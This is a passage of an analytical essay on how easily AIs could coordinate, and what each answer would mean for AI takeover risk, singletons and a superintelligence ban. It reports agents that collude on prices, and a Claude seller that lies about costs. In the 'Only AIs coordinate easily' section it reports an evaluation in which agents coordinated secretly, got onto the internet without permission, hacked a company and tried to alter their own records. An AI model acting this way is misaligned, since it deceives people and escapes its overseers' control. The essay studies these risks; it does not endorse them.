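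The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simulated selection could end with a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents. In a harder game, in which players moved around a grid and could make their opponent lose points by taking certain coins, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. The programs examined each other's code much less after the first game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents found that simple strategies like tit for tat, which respond only to earlier moves, worked nearly as well as more complicated ones. Readable code would matter more in a one-time encounter, which has no earlier moves to respond to.

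In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submit descriptions of their strategies in plain language instead of programs. One player has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both descriptions and decides what the first player's strategy requires. A player's utility from receiving *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so returns diminish. Receiving half therefore adds ln 31, or about 3.43, to a player's utility, while giving half away subtracts ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68. A strategy gains overall from sharing with five players if that persuades one more player to share with it.

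The strategy that shared only with players who would share with it scored highest of the nine. The one that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Two copies of the winning strategy face the same circular problem as two FairBots, since each shares only if the other would. Claude decided, without any proof, that both would share, although it would have been equally consistent to decide that neither would.

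This suggests that AIs could base agreements on descriptions that no theorem prover could handle. But Claude applied every strategy as written, so no player could display one strategy and follow another. Real agents would still have to show that their descriptions were true.

### Prices, markets and bargaining

When sellers cooperate, their customers can lose. Suppose two sellers of the same product each pay 4 for a unit and charge either 10 or 8. A hundred customers buy from the cheaper seller, or divide equally if the prices match. If both charge 10, each makes 50 × 6 = 300. A seller that cuts its price to 8 takes every customer and makes 400, but if both charge 8, each makes only 200. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. If they set prices every week, both can keep charging 10 without communicating, because each expects the other to match any cut.

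*Institutional AI* (2026) describes work from 2020 in which fairly simple pricing programs, each learning separately by trial and error, arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models can also keep prices high without being told to. In another experiment that *Institutional AI* describes, companies run by language models divided up the market for several products, again without communicating.

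In 2026, AI agents that could talk to each other made explicit agreements to keep prices up in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs in which agents run competing vending machines.

These experiments are some of the best evidence that AIs can coordinate at the expense of people outside their arrangement, and strategic reasoning explains the results better than helpfulness does. But a seller's agent that keeps prices high at the customers' expense is doing what its owner wants, which is different from joining other AIs against the people it works for. Some evidence suggests that agents also cooperate when nobody wants them to. According to Duclaux and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents under evaluation had cooperated in unintended ways.

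Agents that shop for people have had more basic problems. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in 2025, customers' agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so businesses gained more by answering quickly than by making a better offer. Affonso cites another test in which the choice of model largely determined which product sold. One fitness tracker made up 45% of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper and 6% when GPT-5.1 was. A market of such agents would not yet put resources to their best use, even if every agent tried to serve its owner.

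Models have done better at bargaining over a fixed sum. In one of Affonso's games, two players each demand a share and get it only if the two demands add up to no more than the total. When different models played each other, most demands were between 32% and 51% of the sum, so most pairs could reach a deal. The demands mostly stayed in this range regardless of how often the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

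An equal split is an obvious focal point for models trained on similar text, and it may help even agents with opposed goals avoid a fight. It is less useful when the parties differ in power or needs, and a game between two identical players cannot show how agents would act in that case.

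## What each answer would mean for AI risk

What happens to humans depends not only on how easily AIs coordinate, but also on how many powerful AIs there are, what they want, and whether humans can take part in their agreements. Humans could prosper even if the AIs agreed on everything, as long as one powerful AI in the group cared about them. Humans could also lose everything without any agreement among AIs, if one AI became too strong for the others to stop. These conditions combine into four main cases.

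### One AI outgrows every rival

An AI with no serious rival has nobody to coordinate with, so the dispute about agreements among AIs is irrelevant in that case. Property law would not restrain such an AI, as Assadi accepts. Whether one appears depends on how quickly AIs can improve themselves and how far behind its competitors are.

Assadi bases his forecast on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. The key number, *r*, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of cumulative research takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6.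 The formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and progress slows.

Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* has been above 1 for AI in recent years. But he gives an explosion only a 5–10% chance, because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. During an explosion, nobody would have time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data. He points out that they could discover new facts about chess without leaving a room, but not about geography.

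He last edited that estimate in January 2026, and the evidence since then mostly points toward faster progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after AIs had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They also cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The share of its research and development that AIs completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

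In November, the evaluation organization METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

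Assadi's 5–10% estimate now looks low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But none of this evidence tests Assadi's main reason for doubt, because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, though this does not show that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing. Chan and colleagues leave the same question open. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must.

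Even an intelligence explosion would not necessarily produce a singleton. Suppose one AI is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models are about that far behind the best closed ones. If both AIs double their capability every year, the leader is always about 1.26 times as capable as its rival. If they double every month, it is 16 times as capable, and if they double every week, more than 100,000 times. Large training runs now take three months or longer, so doubling every week would require ways to improve a model without retraining it. The leader would also have to use its advantage to take control before the rival caught up, perhaps by breaking into the rival's computers and sabotaging its training. Good computer security at every AI company therefore makes a singleton less likely.

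In this case, human survival depends on one AI's goals, and its builders may not get a second chance to get them right. Even the prospect of this outcome is dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which gives its rivals the same reason to strike first as the declining state in Fearon's model.

### Only AIs coordinate easily

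If several superintelligences can agree on almost anything and humans cannot join them, the AIs no longer need a property system that includes humans. Humans then keep something only if an AI with influence over the agreement wants them to.

A single superintelligence that cares about humans might be enough to secure a share for them. Suppose 20 superintelligences have equal power, and each independently has a 5% chance of caring enough about humans to insist on that share. There is then a 64% chance that at least one does, compared with 5% if there is only one superintelligence. If one does, easy coordination would help humans, because the others would rather concede a small share than fight over it.

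However, the chances are unlikely to be independent. Companies train AIs by similar methods on much of the same text, so a mistake that makes one AI indifferent to humans could make all 20 indifferent, and the chance that at least one cares about humans could be close to 5% again. Caring about humans would also make an AI vulnerable to extortion. If it would give up a tenth of its resources to prevent harm to humans, another AI could profit by credibly threatening that harm.

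AIs will probably get better at coordinating gradually, so people may see small conspiracies before large ones. They may have seen one already. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that agents can organize against their operator's rules. It is weaker evidence about AIs with conflicting goals, because these agents all had the same kind of task and little to bargain over.

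Developers who expect this case should not count on AIs to report one another, and giving AIs property would at best delay the danger. They would do better to make sure that at least one of the strongest AIs really cares about humans, or to build none of them until somebody knows how to do that.

### Humans coordinate easily too, with AI help

AI could also make agreements easier for people. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs by searching, negotiating and buying for their owners. In a program thesis published by ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) describes agents that faithfully represent people in negotiating and verifying agreements.

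The fullest account is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero. Cities such as London already charge trucks for entry, but the charge doesn't reflect how much each household minds the fumes. Krier thinks agents could settle much larger disputes the same way, including ones over new buildings, and that 10,000 poor residents could instantly form a coalition to bargain against a polluting factory.

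Easier negotiation would not stop people from exaggerating. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each has a reason to demand far more than they would accept. Krier suggests that homeowners privately tell a program the least they would accept, and that the program make one offer and pay everyone the same price. He claims that nobody could then gain by overstating, but that depends on how the program sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, and the developer would pay up to 160 in total. If the program uses the highest figure, each owner gets 30. But if the third owner says 50, each gets 50 and the developer still agrees. A price that doesn't depend on anyone's answer removes this temptation but can block a good deal. If the price is 25 each, the third owner refuses, even though the developer would have been willing to pay all three 30.

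Krier's other remedy is to tax owners on whatever value they claim. At a rate of 1%, an owner who tried to block a project by claiming that a house was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. This deters bluffing, but it also punishes owners who honestly value their homes highly.

Readers of the essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog raised other objections. One argued that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces it, and that AI agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do. Another pointed out that some transaction costs carry useful information. Employers could once take a carefully written application as some sign of interest, but AI lets anyone send hundreds.

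Experiments suggest that agents also need institutions before they can bargain at scale. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent one good and made it want another. Two agents could barter successfully, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the trades succeeded. A central planner and IOUs each helped only a little, and the agents never came to use the IOUs as money. With money and an exchange, every agent got what it wanted. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with little information about its GPT-5.1 buyer refused an offer of 26 for an item, falsely claiming that it cost more than that to produce, and the two made no deal.

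Some problems would remain even if negotiation used no resources. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers companies that replace workers with AI, which leaves those workers with less to spend at other companies. Suppose each of ten companies saves 10 by automating but costs every company, itself included, 2 in lost sales. Whatever the others do, each company gains 8 by automating, but if all ten automate, each ends up 10 worse off. Workers' agents cannot fix this by bargaining with their own employer, because most of the harm falls on other companies. The ten companies could agree not to automate, but each would prefer to stay out while the rest signed. A contract that took effect only if all ten signed would help, provided that the other nine would really refuse a smaller deal if one stayed out and that no new company could enter the market.

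The most serious limit for AI risk, which Krier takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that whoever holds political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it, because nobody more powerful can enforce the promise. Krier proposes automated audits and public records that would make abuse harder to hide. He also relies on a state to enforce contracts and to forbid risks that nobody can put a price on, such as engineered pandemics. These safeguards could work while the state is stronger than any agent, but they would not bind a coalition of superintelligences that had become stronger than the state.

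AI-assisted bargaining is most valuable before superintelligence exists, because it could help governments and companies agree on how to build it. The same tools might help AIs coordinate with one another.

### Coordination stays hard for everyone

If AIs coordinate badly, they are less likely to conspire against humans, but they may also fail to stop one another. Suppose the strongest AI has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each. Together the rivals have 60, which is enough to contain it. But if the leader's power grows by 30% a year and theirs by 20%, it will be stronger than all three combined after about five years. Each rival would prefer that the other two take the risk of confronting the leader, and if they all wait too long, the leader will win.

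Players of strategy games usually unite against a leader, because they can talk freely and all see what will happen if they don't. AIs could do the same, and their alliances might settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength. The market-based view depends on something similar, with AIs coordinating well enough to punish one that seizes power but not well enough to divide up what humans own. Both can be true, since AIs could all agree to punish acts that existing law already prohibits, while robbing humans would require a new arrangement. But AIs that had learned to act together against a leader could later do the same against humans.

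A standoff between blocs could also end in war for the reasons Fearon gives. Humans might suffer most, even if neither side meant to harm them, because they need farms, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, while an AI can keep copies of itself in sealed bunkers.

Humans could lose influence without any war or theft, and without any AI planning it. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this danger gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. As AIs replace people in these roles, institutions lose these reasons to respond to human wishes. Competition speeds up the process, since a company or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that does not. Chan and colleagues similarly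 warn that automating the functions of a state could reduce the human support anyone needs to seize power.

Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%. Humans spend part of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while AIs reinvest all of theirs, so their wealth grows by 10%. After about 99 years, AIs would own half. Humans would be more than 100 times as rich as at the start, so they need not be worse off. But they would have to outbid AIs for land and energy, which do not grow with the economy, and they might no longer be able to influence the laws that protect their wealth.

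Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose giving people more capital before their labor loses its value. They suggest gradually distributing tradeable rights to unowned resources in space, which would give everyone a stake in future growth without taking anything from present owners. The rights would have value only if AIs respected them, so the proposal addresses the risk that people slowly become poorer, but not the risk that AIs seize their property.

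### Policies that help in one case and hurt in another

Nobody knows which case will arise, and several popular measures help in some cases but do harm in others. If AIs can inspect one another, they can enforce contracts and avoid war, but they can also conspire more easily. Spreading advanced AI among many companies makes a singleton less likely, but more competitors may race harder and skip safety work. Having many AIs also helps humans less if those AIs can merge. Strong defenses against takeover would stop a misaligned AI, but they would also stop an aligned AI from disarming its misaligned rivals.

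Property rights for AIs are most promising when several AIs develop slowly and coordinate imperfectly. They offer little protection against a single dominant AI or a coalition of AIs that excludes humans, and either could use its earnings to prepare a takeover.

Better information is useful in all four cases. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies report how much of their research is done by AIs and how they oversee it. They also recommend that governments consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally. They want some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection, and they call for tools that could verify agreements to slow AI progress. But they note that badly designed tools could let a government hold back every company except its favorite, which would be a step toward the kind of singleton Miller fears.

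### Miller and Yudkowsky on a ban

Yudkowsky and Miller disagreed about policy in their September 2025 debate. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence, according to a description of the event reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*. Miller replied that such a pause would make a singleton more likely, and he considers a singleton the greatest danger.

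A pause could have that effect in several ways. Law-abiding companies would stop, while a secret project or a government that exempted itself could continue without competitors. Whoever enforced the ban would need great power over the world's computers. And if chips kept accumulating during the pause, whoever resumed first could advance very quickly. A ban that held everywhere would rule out secret projects and exempted governments, but its enforcer would still be very powerful and chips could still accumulate. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how well one expects a ban to hold and how much one trusts its enforcer.

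Peterson and colleagues doubt that strict enforcement would work, because governments have failed to stop the huge illegal drug trade despite decades of effort. They also distrust the surveillance it would require. They prefer an automated network that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something that everyone has agreed in advance to forbid. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, began a program along these lines that kept personal data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

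Whether a ban is worth having depends as much on the chance of catastrophe without one as on the chance that the ban holds. Suppose a ban that holds prevents catastrophe, while one that fails leads to catastrophe 90% of the time, because whoever breaks it has no rivals. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely without a ban should want one even if it will almost certainly fail. Someone who thinks it is 20% likely should want a ban only if it has more than a 78% chance of holding.

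Beliefs about coordination explain part of this gap, and they matter more for Miller than for Yudkowsky. If Miller became convinced that superintelligences would easily form a single coalition, he would no longer see a world with many AIs as a safe alternative to a singleton, and he would lose his main reason for preferring competition. He might still reject a ban out of distrust for its enforcers. Yudkowsky would probably still want the ban even if he became convinced that superintelligences would always struggle to coordinate. He also thinks that one AI might win outright, and that even AIs that needed law among themselves would not extend it to humans. To change his mind, someone would have to show that people can align a superintelligence or that humans would have lasting value to misaligned ones.

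### Asking humans to coordinate

Yudkowsky expects AIs to reach agreements easily, but his remedy, a global ban on building superintelligence, requires humans to reach one of the hardest agreements in their history. Critics see a tension between these positions. The ban is hopeless if the world's governments can't agree to forgo the most powerful technology ever and check that nobody cheats. If they can, coordination may not require superhuman ability, and humans might also manage to take part in agreements with AIs.

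The two expectations are compatible because they concern different agreements. Under a ban, humans would be dealing with other humans, whom they understand fairly well, and would mostly have to monitor chip factories and data centers rather than verify a superintelligence's mind. Peterson and colleagues note that treaties and inspections have helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons since the Second World War, partly because nuclear facilities are large enough to see from space. The biggest data centers are similarly hard to hide. But this advantage may not last. If better software halved the number of chips needed to build a superintelligence every year, a project would need only about a thousandth as many after ten years.

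A ban might also require less self-sacrifice than it seems to. Suppose two governments can each build a superintelligence or refrain. A government gets 10 if it builds the first one and the AI obeys, 1 if the other government builds the first one and the AI obeys, 3 if neither builds one, and 0 if the AI escapes control and kills everyone. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows the average payoffs if the AI has a 10% chance of obeying.

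| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0.1, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.55 |

This is a stag hunt. Each government prefers to refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and would build only out of fear that the other will. If the chance that the AI obeys were 50% instead, building alone would be worth 5 and building would be the dominant strategy. The change occurs at 30%, so governments that put the chance lower than that would mainly need reassurance about each other. Between 30% and about 55%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need penalties as well. Above about 55%, both would do better if both built than if both refrained, so neither would want a ban.

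Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that even the reassurance is as hard to provide as people assume. She observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk while their companies race to build it, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause. They would also need China's leader, but she sees no reason to assume that he could not be persuaded. Her question is fair, although she does not explain how a pause would bind a company that none of the four controls. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published after Grace's April 2026 piece, reports that Amodei is calling for coordination to slow the most advanced AI development and announces that outside evaluators will check the company's figures. Those steps would make a pause easier to verify, but they do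 not commit any company to one.
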